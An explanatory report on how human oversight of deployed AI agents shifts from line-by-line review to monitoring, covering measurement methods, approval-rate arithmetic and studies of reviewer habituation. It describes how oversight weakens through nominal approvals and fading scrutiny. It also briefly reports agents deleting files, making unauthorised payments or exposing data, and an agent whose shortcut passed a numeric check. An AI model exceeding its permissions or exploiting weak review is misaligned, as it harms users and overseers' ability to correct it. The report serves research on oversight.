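# How human oversight of deployed AI agents moves from checking outputs to monitoring, and why

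## What are active evaluation and passive monitoring of an AI agent?

Human oversight of an AI agent means noticing and correcting its errors. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as files, code or web services. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers and analyse data. Somebody has to watch the results, and how they do so can change considerably in the months after deployment.

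A hypothetical programmer at a payments company begins using a coding agent in January. She reads each change the agent proposes to the company's software line by line before accepting it, and she often asks for corrections. By July the agent proposes more changes in a day than she used to read in a week. She has written a large set of automated tests that run the software and check that it behaves as it should. Every change goes through these tests. Those that pass go into the product, and she opens the code only when a test fails.

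Programmers work at both ends of this range. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) quotes one who reads and approves "every single line" of serious software, and another who is content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows movement from the first end towards the second in usage logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval roughly 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching it.

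It is unclear whether the programmer's checking has got worse since January. She reads far less code, but nobody counted the errors she missed when she read all of it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) argues that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change. He is probably right about faults that a test can expose, but a passing test doesn't help with faults that nobody thought to test for.

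### Who does the checking, and what counts as checking

The programmer is an overseer, a person responsible for noticing and correcting an agent's errors. An overseer whose task is to judge particular outputs or actions is a reviewer. The programmer's employer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use. The company that built the agent is its developer, or "provider" in the European Union's AI Act. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained that, for high-risk systems, the law requires the provider to determine suitable oversight measures and the deployer to assign people with the competence, training and authority to carry them out.

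The person overseeing an agent is often just its user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this user must pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time.

Active evaluation means examining an agent's output or proposed action closely enough to form one's own judgement of it. Passive monitoring means letting the agent proceed and attending only to summaries, alerts, samples or visible failures. (Researchers often use "monitoring" more widely. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, apply it to any ongoing observation of a system against a benchmark, close reading included.)

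Active evaluation requires using "one's own judgement". Many agents issue approval prompts, which request permission before the agent takes an action. A person who clicks "approve" without reading the prompt has not evaluated the action, though the company's records will still show a human approval. Such nominal evaluation is easy to mistake for active evaluation, and it is often what passive monitoring replaces.

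### Coverage, depth and timing

"Less checking" can describe separate changes in coverage, depth and timing. Coverage is the share of outputs or actions that people examine. Depth is how closely they examine each one. Timing is when they examine it, and most importantly whether they do so before it takes effect.

The programmer has cut her coverage from every change to the few that fail a test. Her depth may well have increased, because after a failed test she reads the code with a specific problem to look for. Her timing has hardly changed, since the tests run before a change goes live. If she released each change immediately and ran the tests overnight, she might read the same code with the same care, but customers would encounter some of the errors before she did.

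Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors at a German university for three months as they oversaw a chat assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five logged conversations a week and write feedback on the assistant's behaviour. This was active evaluation, but it covered only a small sample of conversations and came too late to help the students in them. The lecturer used the tutors' feedback to update the assistant only once.

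The scales can also diverge within a single group of reviewers. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that as people kept reviewing agent-written code, their inline comments per review, a rough sign of depth, fell by 22%, while the median time before a review arrived grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Counting only completed reviews would have missed both changes.

### In the loop and on the loop

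People discussing human oversight mostly use two terms, "in the loop" and "on the loop", and they use both loosely. Baum and Laux (2026) define them more precisely in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A human is in the loop when the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution, and on the loop when the system produces outputs by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them.

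Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with two neighbouring levels on an older scale of automation. At one level, the computer acts if the human approves. At the next, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. The two may feel much alike to someone watching the screen, but if she is away, only the veto system will act.

Being in the loop fixes two of the three scales. Coverage is complete because every output needs the person's contribution, and that contribution comes before the output takes effect. The definition doesn't set depth, so someone who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day without reading still satisfies it. Baum and Laux conclude that such a person is in the loop but provides no oversight, and that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect better.

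Being "on the loop" specifies much less about how a human oversees a system. Lauber-Rönsberg noted that monitoring may cover every output or only selected samples. It may happen live or through a weekly reading of logs. Baum and Laux classify the timing of a review by whether it happens before or after outputs go out, however long it takes. A reviewer can still stop outputs that are held for a batch review, but once they have gone out, the reviewer can only change what the system does next.

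The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" apply to individual decisions. An agent might need permission to delete a file but not to edit one, so the same programmer is in the loop for deletions and on the loop for edits. A company's statement that it keeps "a human in the loop" therefore means little unless we know which actions the human reviews and how closely.

### Four forms of oversight work

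Overseers do more than examine finished outputs. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 software developers and identified four forms of oversight work, arranged by when each happens.

- Control set in advance ("a priori control") consists of the limits and instructions that a person gives an agent before handing it a task, such as a list of things it must never delete or a file that explains how the existing software fits together.
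- Joint planning ("co-planning") is the work that person and agent do together to settle the goal and the approach. They may draft a plan, or cut a large task into small pieces that the person can test one at a time.
- Real-time monitoring is watching the agent while it works, through its action logs for example, and pausing or stopping it when it strays or gets stuck.
- Post hoc review is examining the agent's work after it has finished, and correcting it or sending it back.

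The boundaries between these forms are not sharp, and Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the scheme as a way of organising what people told them. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, combine the two preparatory forms into one practice, steering. They class approval prompts as real-time monitoring because the agent has paused partway through its work to ask.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) instead classifies autonomy by the user's role. The agent contacts an approver when it fails, reaches a risky point or needs permission. An observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. The paper lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as one of the open questions for the approver role.

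Any of these forms can be thorough or cursory. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This suggests people think harder about plans, although plans may also deserve rejection more often.

The four forms of oversight include work that the programmer at the payments company does before the agent starts, when she writes tests and sets limits. Counting only the lines she reads would miss this work and show only that she read less over the year.

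### Why agents are harder to oversee than single predictions

Much earlier thinking about oversight concerned systems that give the overseer one output at a time to judge, such as a patient's risk score or a prediction about a loan. An agent receives a goal and chooses how to pursue it, so the person delegates some of the judgement as well as the labour. The overseer then has to assess the steps the agent takes as well as the result.

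An agent can take many steps to answer even a simple question. Passi and Singh describe a test in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and an auditor would have had to read a 7,230-word log to check their steps.

A reviewer who skips the log can miss errors in the agent's method. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed averages for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and a reviewer who checked only the number would have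 passed it. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut could have given a false answer on another set of flies.

Agents also act, so their mistakes can do harm directly, whereas a wrong risk score does no harm until somebody relies on it. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that delete files, make unauthorised payments or expose private data while the task is still running. Small early mistakes can also affect every later step. By the time a person reads the final output, it may be too late to prevent the damage.

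Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, one at a time and out of context. Even at that rate, an agent that takes a thousand actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones.

### How many errors a check stops

A simple formula brings these pieces together:

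share of errors stopped = share of errors that reach a human × detection rate × share still correctable

The detection rate here is the share of errors reaching the overseer that she catches. The last factor is the share of caught errors that she can still correct. Coverage determines the first factor, depth strongly affects the detection rate, and timing largely determines the last factor. Gaube and colleagues name similar conditions for successful error detection: the errors must be detectable, the overseer must be able to identify them, and the available interventions must work.

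Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to a piece of software, and 100 of them contain an error that is still correctable when a person looks. Under one arrangement, reviewers approve or reject every change and catch 14 of the 100 errors. That rate is close to the 13.6% that Anthropic measured when it planted a dangerous command among approval prompts. Under another arrangement, an automated check flags suspicious changes and people review only those. The flags cover 80 of the 100 errors, and the reviewers, with fewer changes to review, catch 70% of those 80, or 56 errors.

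The table adds three variations on the same invented numbers.

| Arrangement | Errors reaching a human | Detection rate | Still correctable | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything, hurriedly | 100% | 14% | 100% | 14% |
| Review flagged items, carefully | 80% | 70% | 100% | 56% |
| Review flagged items, hurriedly | 80% | 14% | 100% | 11% |
| Review flagged items carefully, but late | 80% | 70% | 20% | 11% |
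| Review everything, carefully | 100% | 70% | 100% | 70% |

Passive monitoring can stop four times as many errors as nominal evaluation, but it can also stop fewer, depending on how many errors the flags cover and how many of those reviewers catch. If the flags cover 80% of errors, monitoring stops more than nominal evaluation once reviewers catch over 17.5% of the flagged errors. If reviewers catch 70%, the flags need to cover only a little over a fifth of all errors. Careful review of everything stops more errors than any other option in the table, but only if reviewers can keep catching 70% across a thousand changes, which the formula can't determine. The formula also counts all errors equally, even though deleting a customer database is much worse than misspelling a label.

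A related measure is the escape rate, the share of all outputs that contain an error and get past review. In the example, it is 8.6% for hurried review of everything and 4.4% for careful review of flagged items. If a better agent made only 10 errors in 1,000 changes, the hurried reviewers' escape rate would fall to about 0.9%, even if they still missed 86% of the errors. Several months with few problems may therefore reflect a good agent and be little evidence of how well people check its work.

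*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to simulated reviews of food-assistance payments in the United States, where the errors are in benefit cases rather than in an agent's work. In its central case, AI flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged, so they correct 64% of the detectable errors. When the simulated reviewers' success rate rises from 60% to 100%, the number of jurisdictions that reach the study's target rises from 17 to 21 with AI-flagged review alone, and from 24 to 27 with ordinary review of unflagged cases added. Ordinary review helps because the AI cannot detect some kinds of error, however well it performs on the rest.

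The programmer's tests have the same blind spot, and she could look for it by reading a few of the changes that passed. It is harder for her to find out what share of errors she catches herself, because an error she missed in January left no record. She will learn of it only if something breaks or someone else checks.

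## How do researchers study oversight inside organisations?

How closely people check an agent is hard to measure because careful reading and missed errors both leave little record. Researchers can ask people what they do, search the records their work leaves, or set up a review in which the researchers already know where the errors are.

### Asking people and watching them work

Interviews record people's own accounts of their work. Dhanorkar and colleagues held hour-long video interviews with 17 developers and asked what each did before, during and after an agent's run. They did not define oversight, so the developers could describe work that a questionnaire about reviewing would have missed, such as maintaining a file of instructions for the agent. Interviews can also suggest why people work as they do. These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and the researchers suspect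 that cutting tasks into small pieces had made watching seem unnecessary.

But people forget, and they may describe their habits as tidier than they are, so interviews are a poor guide to how often anything happens. The sample also limits what the study can show. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, because non-disclosure agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. All 17 used agents at least weekly, so the study leaves out anyone who had tried them and given up.

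Observing a live deployment relies less on memory. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) covers five months of one agent's use by more than 20 teams at a technology company. The researchers arrived after the agent was introduced, so they had no earlier period for comparison. An observer can see messages and corrections but not silent reading, and people who know they are being watched may check more carefully than usual.

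Surveys reach more people and produce percentages, but these depend heavily on the question asked. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25.0% of 116 respondents reported thoroughly reading every line of AI-generated code before running it. Respondents who said they read more carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often (correlation −0.53). Both answers came from the same people at the same time, so the survey can't show that careful reading prevented the bugs.

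The research organisation METR ended its trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), with a questionnaire that offered three descriptions of how developers read code: not at all, skimming, or every line. None of these fits a developer who reads payment code line by line and skims everything else. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) describes a Finnish survey that asked 163 software professionals how they "validate" code. People in the pilot had understood that word more easily, but it can also describe running the tests without reading any code.

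Survey results also depend on who answers. For *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent 1,231 invitations to programmers on a research panel and received 62 usable responses, about 5%. The respondents thought that AI had made them more productive and had changed little else. But in two years of logs from 800 developers, AI users wrote more code, deleted more of it and switched between tasks more often. JetBrains, the toolmaker that ran the study, had anonymised the logs and recruited the survey panel separately, so part of the difference between the survey and the logs may come from comparing different people.

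### Reading the records

Usage logs are the records a product keeps of what its users and agents did. *AgentLogs* (2026) describes logs from GitHub's cloud agents, which contain the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning text, and every tool call and its result. Logs can cover months of work, and they don't depend on anyone's memory.

Researchers who study logs have to choose which user actions count as oversight, and that choice can change their findings a great deal. In the coding sessions of *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but sent a correction after about 46% of prompts. A researcher who counted only interruptions would conclude that these users rarely checked the agent's work.

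Logs are also incomplete. *Soei* (2026) examined 45 real coding sessions and found that about a quarter of the interactions that changed code ended without verification. Some of those developers may have read the code in another window, which the log could not record. Tools that kept only a limited history also dropped the longest sessions, which held half the evidence. People often choose whether to be logged. Developers in SWE-chat had to install a logging tool and save its records alongside their code. *AgentLogs* argues that this biases the sample towards sessions that went well.

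Researchers also use code repositories, which record who proposed a change, who approved it, what they wrote about it and when. They can collect these records from many projects at once and follow the same reviewers for months, as Yu and colleagues did. The records include each reviewer's decision, but not how the reviewer read the code before deciding or what they said to the programmer in person.

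### Creating a situation with known errors

A planted error is a known fault that someone adds to the work under review to test whether reviewers catch it. Planting errors measures the detection rate directly, at least for faults of the kind planted.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would have made the systems look better. Litvak doesn't know how well this mix of errors matches the errors in real papers, and a company that plants errors in its agent's work will usually face the same uncertainty.

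In laboratory studies, researchers can also use sensors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) combined eye tracking and physiological signals with logs and questionnaires for 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent. Unlike logs, eye tracking can distinguish a reviewer who never looked at the faulty line from one who looked and misjudged it. But the setting is artificial because participants have no colleagues waiting and no product to protect, and they know that a camera is following their eyes. Dhanorkar and colleagues complain that much of the evidence on oversight comes from artificial checking tasks like these.

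### Why a rising approval rate is ambiguous

The easiest figure to take from an organisation's records is the approval rate, the share of outputs that reviewers accept. Suppose a share p of an agent's outputs is faulty, reviewers catch a share d of the faults, and they never reject sound work. They then reject pd of all outputs, which gives:

approval rate = 1 − pd

escape rate = p(1 − d)

| Situation | Faulty outputs (p) | Detection rate (d) | Approval rate | Escape rate |
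|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 80% | 84% | 4% |
| The agent improves | 10% | 80% | 92% | 2% |
| Scrutiny halves | 20% | 40% | 92% | 12% |
| Both happen | 10% | 40% | 96% | 6% |

When a manager sees approval rise from 84% to 92%, the agent may be making half as many errors, or reviewers may be catching half as many. If reviewers originally caught 80% of errors, the number getting through would halve in the first case and triple in the second.

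The last row may be the most realistic, since people have some reason to check a better agent less. Approval there is the highest in the table, and the agent makes half as many errors as at the start, but more errors get past review.

Counting more approvals doesn't help researchers separate the agent's error rate, p, from the share of errors that reviewers catch, d. From an approval rate of 92%, they can work out only that the product pd is 8%. The agent could be getting 8% of its work wrong with reviewers catching every error, or getting everything wrong with reviewers catching 8% of the errors.

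Real reviewers also reject sound work. If the reviewers in the top row rejected 10% of sound outputs, the approval rate would start at 76%. It would rise to 84% if they learned to accept those outputs, even if the agent and the faults they catch stayed the same.

### Review time, comments and waiting time

Researchers who can't measure detection often use proxies for effort. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that don't increase as the agent's work gets more complex. Either pattern may mean that reviewers are paying less attention.

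Shorter review times may also mean that reviewing has become easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed, so neither their speed nor their confidence indicated how well they were checking.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a thought experiment in which measuring only time favours careless review. Two analysts receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief. One checks it against the original company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. Timing the work would show that the careless analyst saved 28 minutes, and only an audit of the finished briefs would reveal the two wrong figures.

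Lijo also ran a version of this with an AI model as the reviewer. When the instructions gave the drafter's error rate as a tenth of its true value, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The result covers one model and isn't direct evidence about people, but the time savings came entirely from checking less.

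Comment counts have the same weakness as approval rates, because a better agent gives reviewers less to comment on. A reviewer may also fix a fault herself or tell the agent about it in chat, without leaving a comment.

Waiting time is an even worse proxy. It runs from when a change arrives to when a review appears, so it includes nights, meetings and time spent on other changes in the queue. A reviewer who leaves a change until the next morning and approves it after ten seconds has a long waiting time and almost no reading time. The longer waits that Yu and colleagues found could reflect a growing backlog just as well as closer reading.

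### How to tell a better agent from weaker checking

The approval rate is much more useful when someone also measures either the share of outputs that are faulty (p) or the share of faulty outputs that reviewers catch (d). Suppose reviewers approve 92% of outputs and catch 40% of planted errors. If they catch natural errors at the same rate and reject no sound work, then 20% of outputs are faulty (8% divided by 40%) and the escape rate, the share of all outputs that are faulty but approved, is 12%. If they had caught 80% of the planted errors, the same approval rate would imply an escape rate of 2%.

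Studies that test reviewers with planted errors also need to include sound outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested AI reviewers on planted defects in scientific code and on 69 changes with no planted defect. The model that caught the most defects, 46 of the 47 that reached it, also rejected 40 of the 69 changes with no planted defect. Most of the objections to these changes named real weaknesses, so some of the changes had faults of their own.

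Independent re-review measures escapes more directly. A second person examines a random sample of approved outputs without knowing who approved them or why. If she finds faults in 26 of 200, then 13% of approved outputs are faulty, which at 92% approval is again an escape rate of 12%. Re-review doesn't require invented errors, but the second reviewer also misses faults, and experts may disagree so much about what counts as an error that her judgment can't be treated as the correct answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three people judged whether 40 AI-written data analyses contained major methodological errors. Their average agreement was 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

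Defect records, such as bug reports, reversed changes and repeat complaints, capture errors that mattered to somebody, but they arrive late and leave out whatever nobody noticed or reported. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied customer service chats at the online retailer Alibaba. Customers rated only 17% of the chats. The researchers also counted repeat contacts, and found that after 43% of chats the customer came back about the same problem within seven days. This measure doesn't depend on customers filling in a form, though they may return for reasons other than an error.

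Comparing approval rates for the agent's work and human-made work helps researchers rule out causes that affect all reviewing. If the same people approve more of both, the cause may be an approaching deadline or relaxed team standards. If approval rises only for the agent's work, the cause involves the agent, but it could be either better output or greater trust. The comparison also requires enough human-made work, which tends to become scarce as agents do more of the work.

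Following the same reviewer over time also rules out the possibility that a change in the average comes from a change in who is reviewing.

### How a stricter reviewer hid an agent's improvement

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) describes a case at micro1, a recruitment firm. The firm's agent, Zara, conducts live job interviews by voice and video, and held roughly 32,000 to 91,000 a week during the study. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one a fortnight. They scored each recording on nine groups of items, including response delays, interruptions and audio quality, and Zhang and Esposito averaged these scores into one reliability index.

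The raw average rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. (A standard deviation measures how widely the scores of individual interviews spread.) A manager looking at that average would have concluded that months of engineering work had achieved nothing.

But Reviewer A, who scored every batch, worked alone only until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each batch. B was much stricter, scoring the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than A on average.

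This can hide progress. Suppose A gives the agent an average score of 80 in April. The agent then improves, and in July A and B each score half of the same batch of interviews. A's average is 90 and B's is 70, so the July average is 80 and the agent seems not to have changed.

To undo the effect, Zhang and Esposito treated each score as a sum:

score = agent's reliability in that batch + reviewer's severity + noise

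Two reviewers who score the same batch are judging the same agent in the same fortnight, so a consistent gap between their scores comes from one scoring more strictly. Removing that gap puts every score on A's scale. The method assumes that B didn't receive harder interviews than A and that each reviewer stayed equally strict throughout. The gap did vary, from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across the nine batches they shared, but B was stricter in every one.

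After the adjustment, reliability rose by 0.102 standard deviations a month, and by 0.53 between late March and 10 August. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124 a month. Between 9 May and 10 August the adjusted score rose by 0.48, but Reviewer B's arrival pulled the average down by 0.34, which hid most of this rise.

A single correction for strictness would not have been enough. B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than A on response delays, but only 0.13 harsher on the structure of the conversation, and was more lenient on critical failures, such as a session that dropped out. The rate of critical failures also changed differently from the index, rising from 2.8% of interviews to 6.3% in May before falling to 2.5%.

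The adjusted scores would have risen just as they did if A and B had both grown more lenient at the same pace, which is an important weakness for research on fading attention. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge this and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. That is consistent with the agent improving, although the mix of candidates changed over the summer and only some people who have a bad interview complain. The improvement is probably real, but the reviewers' scores alone could not have shown it.

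Their dates also show why waiting time is a poor measure of time spent reviewing. Reviewers had typically signed off half of a batch about seven days after the interviews, but nobody spent a week watching the interviews.

### Designing a stronger study

A company that wants to know whether its staff check an agent less closely as they gain experience with it should start measuring before the agent arrives. If reviewers catch 40% of planted errors after a year, that could be a fall from 80% or a rise from 30%, and the company can't tell which without a baseline. The baseline would have to use human-made work, and it may show that people were already missing many errors.

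The Alibaba experiment shows that a company can do much of this during ordinary operations. Wang and colleagues had 14 days of records on 647 customer service workers from before any of them supervised the agent. The company then randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise it for 17 days while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. Comparing how much each group changed removes the effects of earlier differences between the groups and of events that affected everyone. But 17 days is too short to learn much about fading attention, and the company gave the agent to all workers the day after the experiment ended, which left no comparison group.

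Introducing the agent to teams at different times allows a longer study without permanently denying anyone the agent. A company with twelve teams could give the agent to three of them each quarter, in random order. If experience reduces checking, detection should fall at about the same interval after each team's own start. If it falls in every team in the same week, the cause is probably something else that happened that week. However, Zhang and Esposito note that staggering wouldn't reveal whether a review programme makes an agent better, because a repair to a shared agent reaches every team at once.

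The agent should stay the same throughout the study, but this is hard to ensure. Zara's underlying models kept fixed version names, yet its measured reliability rose most in late May, and no logged release explains the rise. The supplier may have updated a model without changing its name, the company may have altered a setting outside its code records, or the candidates may have changed. A dated snapshot of the model and a full record of settings would rule out some of these explanations. Few companies will keep an outdated agent running for a year, but they can save a set of its early outputs and mix some into later reviews. Even an unchanged agent may make more errors if people start giving it harder tasks.

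The study therefore still needs planted errors, spread across the whole period and mixed with sound work. With 50 planted errors in each period, a fall in detection from 80% to 70% could easily be due to chance, but with 300 that would be unlikely. If one output in a hundred contains a planted error and each reviewer handles 50 outputs a day, 20 reviewers would need about 30 working days to see 300 of them. If a reviewer approves a planted error, someone must remove it before it reaches a customer.

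Independent auditors should examine finished work from teams with and without the agent, and Lijo recommends that they not know which teams used it. A working group at the seminar that Langer and colleagues organised proposed measuring performance with and without oversight, and combining numbers with interviews. Even a good randomised comparison measures average effects, not the effect on each task. Lijo's re-analysis of METR's trial could establish only that AI had sped up between 3% and 82% of the tasks. A study of oversight could similarly find that detection fell by ten points on average without showing which outputs got less attention because of the agent.

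Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not where. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the results to judge performance. The detection rate may also become less useful as a measure once it is a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Reviewers whose bonus depends on catching planted errors have good reason to learn what those errors look like. They could then catch more of them while missing as many real errors as before.

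## Do reviewers check less as they gain experience with an agent?

The clearest evidence that reviewers check less with experience comes from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and review each other's changes. Yu and colleagues followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code there in 2025 and found that they approved more and commented less over time. Later GitHub records seem to show the opposite. In logs from Claude Code, experienced users gave up approval prompts but interrupted the agent more often. None of these records show how many errors people caught.

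### What changed among 400 reviewers

An agent on GitHub usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that waits until someone merges it into the project or closes it. A reviewer can approve the change, ask for corrections or leave comments. Yu and colleagues used AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests to projects that at least 100 GitHub users had bookmarked. The dataset contains 16,895 reviews by 2,494 people. They kept only the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten pull requests. These people wrote 11,429 of the reviews. Half of them wrote 17 reviews or fewer, while 52 wrote 50 or more.

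The researchers compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. They also divided the reviews into ten equal groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Reviews compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 30.1% | 36.8% | First and second halves |
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenths |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenths |
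| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenths |
| Median time until the review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second halves |

In the first tenth, about 61% of reviews neither approved a change nor formally asked for corrections, and a change could go through several such reviews before someone approved it. The low approval rates therefore don't mean that reviewers turned most changes down.

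In a test on the 400 pairs of halves, the probability that chance alone would produce such a consistent rise was less than one in a million. A few prolific reviewers don't explain the rise either, since counting every reviewer equally gives nearly the same result, from 30.5% to 36.6%. But approval rates rose for only 52% of reviewers, while they fell for 28% and didn't change for 20%. These individual figures are rough, because a typical reviewer has only about eight reviews in each half, so one extra approval moves the rate by about 12 points.

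### Was the rise 6.7 points or 14.5?

Yu and colleagues emphasize the larger figure, the 14.5-point rise from the first tenth to the last. It is larger mostly because it compares the first and last tenths rather than the averages of the two halves. If approval rose steadily by 14.5 points from the first tenth to the last, the average of the last five tenths would exceed that of the first five by only about 8 points.

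The larger figure could also arise because each tenth contains a different mix of reviewers. Perhaps the researchers listed everyone's first review, then everyone's second, and so on, and split that list into tenths. The last tenths would then come from prolific reviewers, because someone who wrote 12 reviews has no fortieth. For example, if nine people each wrote ten reviews and always approved 25% of the time, and one person wrote 100 and always approved 45%, approval would rise from 27% over everyone's first ten reviews to 45% afterwards without anyone changing how often they approved.

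This can't happen if the researchers instead divided each person's own reviews into tenths, because everyone with ten or more reviews would then appear in every tenth. Their description fits either method. The second seems more likely, since the first five tenths average 29.3% and the last five 36.7%, very close to the figures for the halves. Prolific reviewers therefore probably explain little of the 14.5 points. The 6.7-point rise between the halves is still the safer figure, because each reviewer contributes to both halves and the significance test covers only that comparison.

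The 22% fall in inline comments also compares the first tenth with the last. Comments fell between the first and second halves too, by more than chance would readily explain, but the paper doesn't give the size of that fall. For change requests, it reports the same rates, 11.2% and 5.6%, for the two halves as for the first and last tenths. The five earlier tenths average 8.9% and the five later ones 6.7%, so the drop from 11.2% to 5.6% is probably between the first and last tenths.

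### Can the data separate experience from the date?

If approval rises because a reviewer has seen many agent changes, the cause may lie in the reviewer. If it rises with the date, the cause may be something that happened to everyone, such as an update to the agent. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the two with a model fitted to each of 343 reviewers:

log-odds of approval = a + b × (reviews so far) + c × (date)

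The model expresses probabilities as log-odds. The experience coefficient, b, was positive for 65% of reviewers and averaged +0.11, while the date coefficient, c, was positive for 46% and averaged −0.007. The researchers concluded that experience drives the rise.

For any one reviewer, though, the count and the date only ever increase together. If she reviews one change every r days, the date is just her starting date plus r times her count, and the model becomes:

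log-odds of approval = constant + (b + c × r) × (reviews so far)

If a reviewer works at a steady pace, we can estimate only the sum b + cr, and an effect of experience alone would fit the data exactly as well as an effect of the date alone. We can separate the two only when the pace is uneven, such as six reviews in one week and then none for a month, and a typical reviewer has just 17 reviews from which to estimate both. Pooling hundreds of reviewers helps, and 65% is well above the 50% expected by chance.

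That uneven pace creates another problem, because reviews made close together may be of the same pull request. A reviewer who comments twice on each pull request and then approves it will seem to become more likely to approve during each burst of reviews, and less likely when the next pull request arrives. In the model, this would appear as a positive effect of experience and a negative effect of the date, which is the pattern Yu and colleagues found.

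Reviewing changes in several rounds could even raise a reviewer's approval rate from the first half of her reviews to the second. Suppose she reviews five changes, each in three rounds that end in approval. She approves in her 3rd, 6th, 9th, 12th and 15th reviews, which is two of her first seven (29%) and three of her last eight (38%), although the way she reviews hasn't changed. She also comments less often in the second half, because her comments come in the rounds before approval. With four or six changes the halves would be equal, so the average effect over many reviewers would be smaller, but not zero.

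How much this matters depends on how often people returned to the same change, which the paper doesn't report. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed a filtered version of the same dataset and found an average of 4.94 reviews for each pull request by GitHub's agent, Copilot, though not necessarily all by one person. Yu and colleagues found their largest rise for Copilot, 9.1 points, and it is the only rise for a single agent that is clearly above zero. But Pinna and colleagues found that the share of Copilot's pull requests that people eventually merged stayed roughly level. Fewer rounds before approval would produce both results, whether the code needed fewer corrections or reviewers insisted on fewer. Counting only each reviewer's first response to each pull request would remove the effect of repeated rounds.

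### What the human-written changes rule out

To check whether reviewers had become more lenient with everyone, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes in 30.7% of reviews and human-written changes in 37.8%. By June, approval of human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, and approval of agents' changes was about 10 points higher. The July figure for human-written changes is lower still, at 22.2%, but is based on only 207 reviews.

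If reviewers had become more lenient in general, both rates would have risen, so this comparison is evidence against that explanation. But it doesn't follow each reviewer over time. Although 728 people reviewed both kinds of change, only 26 reviewed enough of the agents' changes in both periods to be compared that way.

The mix of agents also changed during these months. In the version of the dataset that Pinna and colleagues used, Devin is the only agent with pull requests in January. Claude Code appears in late February, and Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Copilot appear in May. Comparing approval of agent-written changes in January and July therefore partly means comparing one product with a mixture of five. The human-written changes may also have become harder to approve, if programmers began handing their simpler tasks to agents.

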